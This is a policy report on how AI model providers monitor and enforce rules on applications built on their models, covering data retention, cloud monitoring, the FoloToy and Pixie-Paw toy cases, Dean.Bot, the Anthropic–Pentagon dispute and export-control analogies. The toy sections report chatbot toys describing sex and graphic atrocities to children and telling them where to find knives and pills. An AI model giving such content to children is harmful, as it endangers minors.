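The most obvious way to identify a person across applications is by a hash of their email address, computed the same way in each one. The provider could then add up that person's suspicious activity across every application and enforce a ban in all of them. It would also have a single record of what the person had asked tutoring, legal and therapy apps, which could be as useful to a court or a thief as to a safety team. The record would not include the person's name, but a signed letter in one prompt could reveal it. Hashing offers limited protection, because anyone with a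 list of email addresses can hash them and look for matches.

A shared identifier would also make each mistake more harmful. In the gateway example, about 500 innocent people were flagged. With a shared code, a wrongly blocked user could lose every product built on the provider's models, instead of the one application they would lose with separate codes. Those products might include one the user needs for work, and the user might not know which product led to the block.

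Catching ordinary rule-breakers doesn't seem to justify this. Under a narrower scheme, builders would compare codes only after a person has confirmed serious abuse, which would leave everyone else's activity unlinked. This would catch fewer people, and it would still need some common code and a way to appeal.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Hospitals, banks and law firms often want a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. The text still passes through the provider's computers, so classifiers can check each request as it arrives. For these customers, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests to its cybersecurity models, so an error may appear partway through an answer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a legal exception, under which the company keeps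 images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

Without retention, a provider mainly loses the history of requests, so reviewers can't reread last week's and software can't compare them with today's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and discarding it is not enough. It adds that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without a record of normal traffic. For these reasons, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that customers with zero retention must generally turn retention on for the part of their account that uses those models.

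Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under that rule, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to avoid the dilemma, and Anthropic announced one around the same time.

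In both schemes, the records can be stored on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems scan them for patterns over time. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends its flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives the customer the full alert and gives OpenAI only its category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act. The customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

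Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to know and can act. It looks weaker when the customer is the offender. A company that sells undetectable essays would gain little from an alert that its users are buying essays. OpenAI would at least receive a label, if its system looked for that kind of abuse. Anthropic does not rely on customers alone, however, since it says its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to eligible zero-retention customers while they wait for the new scheme.

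Neither company has published figures on how much misuse these systems catch. The DeepLearning.AI article rightly points out that software has to unlock data to scan it, so a promise that employees cannot see the text is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how its software would unlock and scan the data, published an independent audit, or disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing its version with early customers and planned a technical paper for September.

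### Who watches on Amazon, Microsoft and Google?

The company that runs the model usually does the monitoring as well.

| Platform and model | Who monitors | What the model's provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI and Claude models | AWS | None of the retained text |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Microsoft | No prompts or answers |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude models | Anthropic, which runs them | The traffic it processes |
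| Google's cloud, Gemini models | Google | Google is also the provider |

AWS makes exceptions to its 30-day retention on Bedrock. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to retain their traffic to OpenAI models, and customers eligible for Anthropic's new scheme have zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until the end of 2026. AWS also checks images for child sexual abuse material and may block the request and report it to the authorities.

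Microsoft's system looks for recurring signs of abuse, then selects a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. An AI model reviews the sample first. Microsoft employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. Some customers can get permission to turn off both the storage of their prompts and answers and the human review. Microsoft warned in a 2025 version of its documentation that detection may then be less accurate. If its automated checks still find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

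Google's cloud platform, long sold as Vertex AI, offers Google's models and other companies'. Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini described automated checks, logging of suspicious prompts for up to 30 days and review by authorised employees, with exemptions for some customers. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models also applies on the platform.

Splitting the work this way can make misuse harder to detect even if every cloud company does its part well. Vercel attaches the same safety identifier to a request for an OpenAI model whether it goes through Microsoft or Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore each see part of one user's activity under the same identifier, while OpenAI sees neither part. Unless the companies share what they see, only the gateway and the builder can connect the two parts.

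### Harmless parts and missing context

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. If our pupil asks for an outline on Monday, an introduction on Tuesday and three more paragraphs by Friday, each request looks like tutoring, but together they produce a ghostwritten essay. OpenAI gives the same reason for looking across interactions, though its concern is with much more serious misuse, such as threats disguised as routine research. A longer record makes misuse easier to detect but does not prove it, since a pupil who rewrites every paragraph might send the same five requests.

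Providers can look for patterns without employees reading conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops groups too small to protect anyone's privacy, and a model describes each remaining group. Another check looks for any remaining private information. Analysts can see, for example, that many people are asking for help with job applications, but they do not see the applications.

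The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran it on a million real conversations from Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used prompts with similar structures, and Anthropic removed them. It has also used Clio to find people trying to resell access to Claude.

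That is encouraging for application oversight because Clio doesn't need names or a shared identifier. A provider that ran such a system on one builder's traffic could find that nine-tenths of a "revision aid" consists of finished essays, which is better evidence about the product than any one request. But the accuracy figure measures how well Clio sorts topics, not how many abusers it finds. Clio drops small groups, so it will tend to miss a rare abuser. It also needs conversations to analyse, so it can't do much for customers whose data the provider never keeps.

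Even with a complete record, a provider may not be able to tell what an application is for. AWS warns its public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples are police analysts reviewing threats and health workers processing notes from crisis interventions, whose work involves violent or distressing text. The builder's instructions to the model may explain why the application handles such text, but the provider has to rely on the builder's explanation.

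One solution is to establish the context before requests arrive. OpenAI reviews people and organisations that want to use its models for security work through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and it runs a separate programme for life-science research. A reviewer who sees an alarming request from an approved project then has some reason to believe the work is legitimate. Approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a security firm's approval does not extend to everything else it builds.

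## What has happened when providers enforced their policies against applications?

Most known cases in which a provider cut off an application, or was pressured to, became public because someone outside the provider had tried the product. The best-documented case involves a teddy bear.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 soft toy from FoloToy, a Singapore company, that holds spoken conversations with children. Models from OpenAI and other providers generate what it says. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other chatbot toys for its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). In sessions of up to an hour, Kumma explained sex positions and asked the tester about sexual preferences, as AFP reported. It also explained where to find knives, pills and matches.

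OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out but did not disclose the terms of the suspension, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said its policies forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors, and that it monitors and enforces this rule for every developer on its API. OpenAI did not say whether its monitoring had flagged the bear before PIRG did.

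The monitoring may have had little to detect, since PIRG's testers raised sexual topics on purpose and real children may rarely have done so. But FoloToy's instructions to the model presumably described a toy for children, and OpenAI could have taken that as a reason to test the product itself.

The suspension could address only part of the problem. Landymore notes in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the worst sexual content came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the bear gave the tips on knives and matches while running on a model from Mistral, a French provider. FoloToy could also turn to other suppliers. AFP found that FoloToy's website soon named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as the source of Kumma's chatbot.

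FoloToy took its AI toys off the market, spent what it called a full week on review and testing, and resumed sales before the end of November. By then, the web page where customers choose Kumma's model was offering GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. When PIRG asked again for a report in March 2026, OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

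FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have. It may also have opened a new account under another name, which Landymore considers more than possible in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Or a gateway or cloud platform could have supplied the model, perhaps without knowing about the ban. OpenAI could investigate fairly easily by buying a bear, saying an odd phrase to it, and searching the API logs for that phrase. A match would identify the account, but a request that went through Microsoft's cloud would not appear in those logs.

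Kumma had improved by November 2026, when PIRG tested seven AI toys. The bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in long sessions, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). It is hard to know how much the suspension contributed, since FoloToy also faced bad publicity and had changed models. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny for children as young as three, also faced bad publicity and promised a detailed review in December 2025, but its bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026.

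### Signing up to build a toy

PIRG's March 2026 report also tested what providers ask of new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes.

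NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported that the group found more than two dozen toys advertised online as using leading AI models. At least five were advertised as running on Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for minors. Some of the sellers' claims may be false, but Google's staff could have made the same list by searching online and started asking questions.

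R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, objects that companies that offer no child-safe chatbot themselves let anyone with a credit card use the same technology to build a chatbot for children. OpenAI replied that it has strict policies, runs classifiers and takes action against developers who break the rules. It chose this approach in 2022, when it stopped reviewing applications before launch. The approach has some merit, because a builder can add safeguards that the provider's own chatbot lacks, and Kumma's later results suggest that this can work. But OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after the toy was in shops and a consumer group had published transcripts.

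Anthropic's question about minors would give the company a list of declared children's products to test. It would not stop a dishonest applicant, but a toymaker that answered falsely would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding later.

### Shops remove a plush cat

In November 2026, NBC News bought three AI toys on Amazon, including the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a $160 plush cat. Its maker says it runs on ChatGPT and is suitable for children aged three and up. When asked about historical atrocities, the cat described gang rape and mass executions in graphic detail, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). An adult who asked ChatGPT about the Rohingya genocide would expect a similar answer. The content was unacceptable because the toy was for small children, and a classifier that sees only the text could easily miss that context.

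Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat after NBC contacted them, and Amazon later did the same. Antipov (2026) describes these removals in *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет*, an article on a Russian security site, but mentions no action by OpenAI. He notes that nobody had established which version of the model the cat used.

By early December, Amazon had gone further and removed toys from eight brands, including Contixo and Alilo, and it now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that had campaigned for the removals, said that Amazon had missed a few toys and had not explained how approval would work. In early November, Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that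 the British government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a plush bunny sold for toddlers.

Retailers have an advantage over model providers here, because the recommended age is on the box. But the coalition behind the campaign found listings that promoted a toy for three-year-olds and gave an age range of 16 to 18 further down the page. Retailers also lose control of a toy once they have sold it. Antipov points out that removing a product from a website does not recall it, so the toy cats that children already have can keep talking. The model provider could stop them, because every answer has to come from its model, but only if it knew which account they used.

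### A campaign bot in 2024

OpenAI had acted just as quickly almost two years before the FoloToy case. In January 2024, a political group called We Deserve Better was supporting Congressman Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. It hired the AI start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which spoke with voters in Phillips's manner and disclosed that it was an AI. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account on the Friday before the New Hampshire primary, and the bot lasted only a few days, according to GZERO Media.

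An outsider seems to have prompted this decision too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* attributes the ban to a Washington Post story about the group, whose founders had links to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI may have been especially keen to avoid appearing to favour them, so its speed here is weak evidence of how it treats little-known developers.

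The two companies disagreed about whether the breach was deliberate. OpenAI told Reuters, whose report Rappler carried, that the developer was "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms allowed the bot (NY1, 2024). The disclosure that the bot was an AI fits Delphi's account fairly well, but it would not have made campaigning permissible.

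### Anthropic and the Pentagon

FoloToy and Delphi were small companies that depended on their provider. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to enforce its usage policy against the US Defense Department, which had far more power than either company.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and through software from Palantir, which builds data-analysis systems for the military. Claude was therefore one component of another company's application, running on networks that Anthropic probably could not monitor the way it monitors its own API.

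In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and officials following the raid had Claude on their screens. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that someone from Anthropic discussed the operation with a Palantir executive at a regular meeting. The executive took this as disapproval and informed the Pentagon. Anthropic called that account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. Neither account describes Anthropic detecting a breach in Claude's traffic.

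It is not clear that there was a breach. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's terms banned lethal uses and that direct involvement in gunfire would probably have violated them. Albergotti believes Claude played no meaningful part in the capture and adds that language models usually make up 10 to 20% of a custom Palantir application.

The larger dispute was about future use. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and said that neither exclusion affected current operations.

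Military officials argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use its technology during an operation. They also worried that planners might rely on Palantir's software and discover mid-mission that a company further up the supply chain did not allow what they were doing. The same problem could arise with any integrator. Albergotti has some sympathy with this. He writes that the maker of a fighter jet warns the air force about the plane's limits but doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed them.

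The comparison works less well for Anthropic's two exclusions. A limit on G-force concerns what the jet can do safely, whereas the ban on mass surveillance concerns what Anthropic is willing to help with. A supplier can reasonably turn down work on those grounds if it does so before anyone depends on the product. Anthropic had already turned down such work in 2025, when it refused contractors who wanted to use Claude for federal law enforcement tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

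The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, although one official admitted that this would be difficult because rival models were behind in specialised government work. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and announced that he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a penalty usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). At the time of the announcement, the Pentagon's technology chief was still on the phone proposing that Anthropic allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The announcement, quoted by Built In, barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

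Anthropic said it would challenge the declaration in court, and experts told the Inquirer that it had strong grounds. Even some people who thought the Pentagon was free to end the contract objected to the penalty. In *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein says the Pentagon should have canceled the contract instead. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the Pentagon wanted to destroy Anthropic's whole business.

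Anthropic kept its two exclusions but lost the customer. The threat also put pressure on Anthropic through the integrator, Palantir, which sells to the Pentagon and buys from Anthropic. If Palantir had to choose, it would presumably keep the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Hegseth was insisting on unrestricted access to other providers' models as well. A provider has much less power over a customer that can drive away its other customers than over a homework app that would lose its only model.

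### Audits of OpenAI's GPT Store

A few well-known cases don't show how common violations are. Researchers have tried to measure this in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own names, instructions and sometimes links to outside services. OpenAI hosts these GPTs and reviews them with software and staff, so they should be much easier for it to police than a toy built on its models.

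Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, searched the store for 171 medical keywords in January 2026 and found 6,233 relevant GPTs. They examined 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, the 250 with the fewest and a random 250 from the middle. An automated system used each GPT's name, description, suggested opening questions and policy statements to score it against OpenAI's usage policies. The researchers counted any score above 0.45 as a violation.

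| Group | GPTs examined | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Most used | 1,000 | 54.3% |
| Middle | 250 | 48.0% |
| Least used | 250 | 33.6% |
| All | 1,500 | 49.8% |

The scores don't establish that half of all medical GPTs break OpenAI's rules. The researchers set the threshold with a clustering method, which splits scores into groups of similar values and labels one group as worse even if most of its members comply. The scores also reflect how a GPT is presented. A name like "Instant Diagnosis AI" is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the GPT gives advice requiring a licence.

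Of the 170 audited GPTs that could connect to outside services, only 43% had a privacy policy that the researchers could open. The number of conversations a GPT had was almost uncorrelated with how well it answered a clinical question, so OpenAI can't count on users to steer each other away from the bad ones. OpenAI could check many of the medical GPTs by starting with the most prolific publishers, because 20 accounts had produced 26% of them and one account had produced 690.

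Auditors may also read a policy more broadly than the company that wrote it. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), which examined 1,000 custom GPTs, lists one called "Anti-Communist GPT" as a violation because of its political subject. The rule OpenAI had cited against Dean.Bot a few months earlier was about political campaigning, a much narrower category.

Nobody can audit applications that use an API in the same way, because there is no public catalogue to sample from. PIRG's search for toys that advertise their model is about as close as an outsider can get, and it misses every builder that does not disclose its supplier.

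### Mistaken suspensions

Providers also suspend people who have done nothing wrong. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), OpenAI banned a security researcher in 2026 for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to learn how it works. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologized, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. A company whose only product runs on the model could lose most of its customers during a suspension that long.

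On 8 November 2026, many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Jiqizhixin found that most of the complaints came from people at obvious risk of a ban, such as those who resold or shared access, but some people said they had only used their accounts normally. OpenAI had made no public statement when Jiqizhixin published its article, so the scale of the bans and the reason for them were unconfirmed. People who complain about a ban also have a reason to leave out any violation that led to it.

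Even if most of the bans were correct, it is worrying that many of the users who posted about their bans said they had received no email, because OpenAI usually takes appeals through a link in the email that announces a ban. Those users could not log in or use the link to appeal, and some stood to lose prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients.

Complaints about due process arise because the provider writes the rule, investigates the breach, imposes the penalty and hears the appeal. Delphi said it had misread OpenAI's terms, OpenAI said Delphi had broken them knowingly, and no neutral body could decide between them. The provider can answer that it is a private company choosing its customers, and that delay can also cause harm. For example, if OpenAI had held a hearing before it suspended FoloToy, FoloToy's toy Kumma would have continued to discuss sex with anyone who asked until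 the hearing ended.

That argument justifies suspending first when the danger is serious, but not withholding the reason afterwards or taking 11 days to correct an error. OpenAI promises API accounts a warning and usually a week's grace, which is much better than what people described in November. A builder's customer who is blocked by mistake may have no remedy, because OpenAI cannot yet unblock an individual safety identifier.

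### Who found the misuse?

In the cases of Dean.Bot and the three toys, an outsider exposed the problem.

| Application | Who exposed it | Who acted | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot | The Washington Post, by one account | OpenAI | Within days of launch |
| Kumma | PIRG | OpenAI | One day after the report |
| Pixie-Paw | NBC News | Retailers | After NBC contacted them |
| Alilo's bunny | PIRG, two years running | Amazon | About a year after the first tests |

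The four-out-of-four result is very weak evidence of how much misuse providers catch, because journalists and consumer groups publicise what they find themselves. If OpenAI's software flags a scam application and the company closes the account, the builder does not want to publicise it and OpenAI has no need to. The cases that providers publish are biased in the opposite direction, because a company is less likely to write up misuse it overlooked. Anthropic, for example, has described how it found a network of spam accounts and state media outlets running fabricated news sites.

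To estimate the true share, an outsider would need to know how many applications each provider had warned, suspended and reinstated, what prompted each decision, and how long the application had been running before it. The total number of banned accounts would not be enough, because it would include ordinary chat users and automated spam as well as developers. In its statements about Kumma and Dean.Bot, OpenAI disclosed little beyond the rules that the developers had broken.

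A provider could have found toys like Kumma and Pixie-Paw without reading anyone's conversations, by having someone look through the shops and try the toys, as PIRG and NBC did. Both toys were on public sale and described as being for children, and Pixie-Paw's maker named ChatGPT on its own website.

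## How do export controls verify end users, and can model providers do the same?

Governments verify some exports by sending an official to the foreign factory named in the paperwork to see whether the machine is there and what it is being used to make. PIRG checked AI toys in a similar way, by buying them and talking to them to find out what they would tell children. Factory visits are expensive, so governments also rely on several cheaper checks, most of which are the seller's responsibility. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for most items with both civilian and military uses.

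### How an exporter checks a buyer

Suppose the pump maker in Ohio receives an order for 40 vacuum pumps from a foreign distributor, which says a food-packing company will use them.

The maker starts by classifying the pump. BIS's control list describes items by their technical characteristics and includes large, powerful vacuum pumps because uranium enrichment plants can use them. A listed pump needs a licence for many destinations. A smaller pump can go to most buyers without one, though not to certain buyers or for uses such as building nuclear weapons. A company that sells only small pumps can therefore keep its other checks fairly light.

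Next, the maker checks government lists for everyone involved in the sale, including the distributor, the food company and the shipping agent. The best known is BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American items, and BIS usually refuses that licence. A free government tool searches several departments' lists at once. This screening takes seconds, but it misses a listed company that has set up a new firm under another name.

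The maker may then ask for an end-user statement, a signed document in which the buyer names the end user, describes the end use and promises not to pass the goods on without permission. For many licensed exports to China, the exporter also needs a statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. A dishonest buyer can sign a false statement, but the maker can check specific claims in it, such as whether the food company exists and uses vacuum packing. The statement also makes it harder for the buyer to claim a misunderstanding if the pumps turn up in a weapons laboratory.

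Throughout the sale, the maker has to watch for red flags. BIS's guidance describes buyers who won't discuss the end use, who turn down the installation and training that normally come with the product, or who order something that doesn't suit their business, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. If the food company has one packing line and wants 40 pumps, the maker should find out why before shipping. It can't escape this duty by telling its sales staff not to ask, because the legal definition of "knowledge" covers some deliberate ignorance.

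Finally, American officials may visit the buyer, either before BIS decides on a licence application (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). BIS completed roughly 1,500 of these end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, then a record. But it receives tens of thousands of licence applications a year, and many more shipments need no licence, so an official is very unlikely to visit any particular pump. Because BIS concentrates on buyers it has concerns about, even a complete count of failed checks would not show how common diversion is among ordinary buyers.

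### Buyers that BIS cannot check and buyers that it trusts

BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if it can't complete a check because it can't find the company, the company won't cooperate, or the host government won't allow the visit. Being listed is not an accusation of diversion, but it makes buying American goods slower and more awkward. Exporters can't ship to the company under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual licence, and they must get a signed statement from the company even for items that need no licence.

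In February 2022, BIS added 33 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including two subsidiaries of the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics. BIS removed both subsidiaries by the end of the year, after officials had checked them. In October 2022, it also announced a stricter policy. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can begin moving the company to the much harsher Entity List.

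This gives a company a reason to help with its own verification. Model providers could copy the idea without accusing anyone of misuse. A builder that won't explain what its product does could keep access to ordinary models but lose access to the most capable ones until it answers. AWS already goes further and may suspend customers whose use looks suspect if they don't reply.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves some buyers in advance through its Validated End User programme. A company in an eligible country gives BIS detailed information about its business and agrees to keep records and allow visits. If BIS approves the company, exporters can send it specified items without applying for a licence each time. BIS used the programme mainly for factories in China and India, and added a version for data centres in 2024.

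Approval can end quickly if policy changes. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China at the end of the year. BIS estimated that the withdrawal would add about 1,000 licence applications a year, which shows how much routine work one approval can save.

### Who owns the buyer?

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. As Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains, the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by parties on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. BIS modelled it on a long-standing Treasury rule for economic sanctions.

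The rule added together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of the pump distributor and another owned 25%, the distributor would be restricted, even if the two owners had never cooperated. Because the distributor itself would not be on any list, the pump maker would have to find out who its shareholders were, and in many countries that information isn't public. If the maker knew that a listed company held a stake but couldn't find out its size, the maker had to get a licence or qualify for an exception before shipping.

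The rule was in force for about six weeks. The White House suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade agreement with China, although Thompson Hine notes that the suspension covered all countries. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, exporters don't have to apply the 50% test, but the test will return in January unless BIS acts again.

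Unlike the Affiliates Rule, Anthropic's version has not been interrupted. In September 2025, a few weeks before that rule, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it does not sell, such as China. It restated the restriction in November 2026.

The two rules would exclude different companies, though they look similar. BIS's rule applied to companies with particular listed owners, whereas Anthropic excludes any company majority-owned by companies from an unsupported region. A games studio in Singapore with an unlisted Chinese parent could buy the pumps but could not use Claude. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would pass Anthropic's test, but BIS's rule would restrict it if the Chinese partner were listed.

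Anthropic's test is simpler in one respect, because it depends on where an owner is based rather than whether the owner is dangerous. But Anthropic can't compel a company to reveal its shareholders, and it has no staff in embassies. Checking is even harder if the Singapore studio uses a coding assistant that another company has built on Claude, because only the assistant's developer can ask who owns the studio, and a small developer is unlikely to ask.

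### The same checks for model access

Most of the exporter's checks have a counterpart for a model provider, although providers seldom use all of them on the same customer.

| Export check | Counterpart for a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Stricter conditions for the most capable models | One model serves harmless and harmful purposes |
| List screening | Checks on a customer's identity, location and owners | They usually stop at the paying customer |
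| End-user statement | Questions about the planned product | The builder can lie, or change the product later |
| Red flags | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared product | The provider needs a declaration to compare with |
| End-use check | Reviewing traffic and trying the product | A cloud company may hold the traffic |

Classification is more flexible for models than for pumps. A pump maker can't sell a version of its pump that works normally but can't be used to enrich uranium, whereas a model provider can sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold them as separate products. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was initially available only to a small number of partners.

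The flexibility has a drawback, because the classification is reliable only if the safeguards work. If a user can get around them, a product that the provider classified as safe for everyone starts to behave like the restricted one. Exporters of physical goods rarely have this problem, since a pump's size doesn't change after delivery.

Providers check identity much less consistently. In 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API, which requires customers to show a government-issued identity document to use some of its more advanced models and features. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned developer to keep opening new accounts. But PIRG tested the sign-up process and found that verification doesn't apply to everyone who signs up.

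An identity document is also better evidence of who opened the account than of what the product does. OpenAI could confirm the identity of the homework company's founder without learning that the app is for schoolchildren. To learn that, it would need something like an end-user statement, in which the founder could declare the product's purpose, website and users' ages, and whether it resells access. Most of this would fit on one page, and a reviewer could compare it with the app's advertising and traffic.

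Anthropic already asks new developers questions that cover some of this, but the answers would be more useful if developers had to update them whenever they changed their products.

Vetted-access programmes are the closest counterpart to the Validated End User programme. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and its life-science programme follow the same approach. In each case, the provider examines a small group closely so that it can let them do work its safeguards would block for others. This is much more practical than vetting everyone, and applicants have a strong reason to cooperate.

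A company can pass vetting and still misuse the model, or lose its credentials to someone who will. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring vetted users, just as BIS reserves the right to visit validated companies. Vetting is also less useful if an approved company builds the model into a product for others. OpenAI's project-by-project approvals help to prevent this.

A provider that runs its own model can keep checking how customers use it after the sale, whereas BIS may inspect the pump only once, on a visit the owner expects. But the provider can't learn everything from the traffic, as the FoloToy case showed.

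### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

A company that wants to train a dangerous model needs a great deal of computing power, but not another company's model. It can buy advanced chips or rent them from a cloud company. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud companies should identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable models.

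Egan and Heim based their proposal on banking rules, which require banks to verify their clients and report suspicious ones. The government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify customers whose use exceeded the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer rents and stop the service at any time, which nobody can do with a chip that has already been shipped abroad.

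The threshold makes the scheme practical because very few customers train models at that scale, and nearly everyone else could keep renting computers without extra checks. A computing threshold is much less useful against people who misuse finished applications, because someone can write a thousand scam emails with very little computing power, and the homework app's pupils use even less.

In January 2024, BIS proposed a broader scheme that would have required American cloud companies to set up customer identification programmes, find out which customers were foreign, and verify the identities of those customers and their beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to report some foreign customers who were training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

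The part most relevant to model providers would have required an American cloud company to ensure that its foreign resellers identified their own customers, and to stop dealing with any reseller that didn't. This would have been a flow-down clause backed by the government. Each company would check its direct customers, and the American company would need to know whether its resellers were checking theirs, but would not necessarily have to collect every customer's documents itself.

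In January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the proposals on resellers and AI training. The general requirement to identify foreign customers was based on an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021, but the proposal stalled anyway.

BIS issued a narrower rule on remote computing in November 2026, which took effect on the 19th. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

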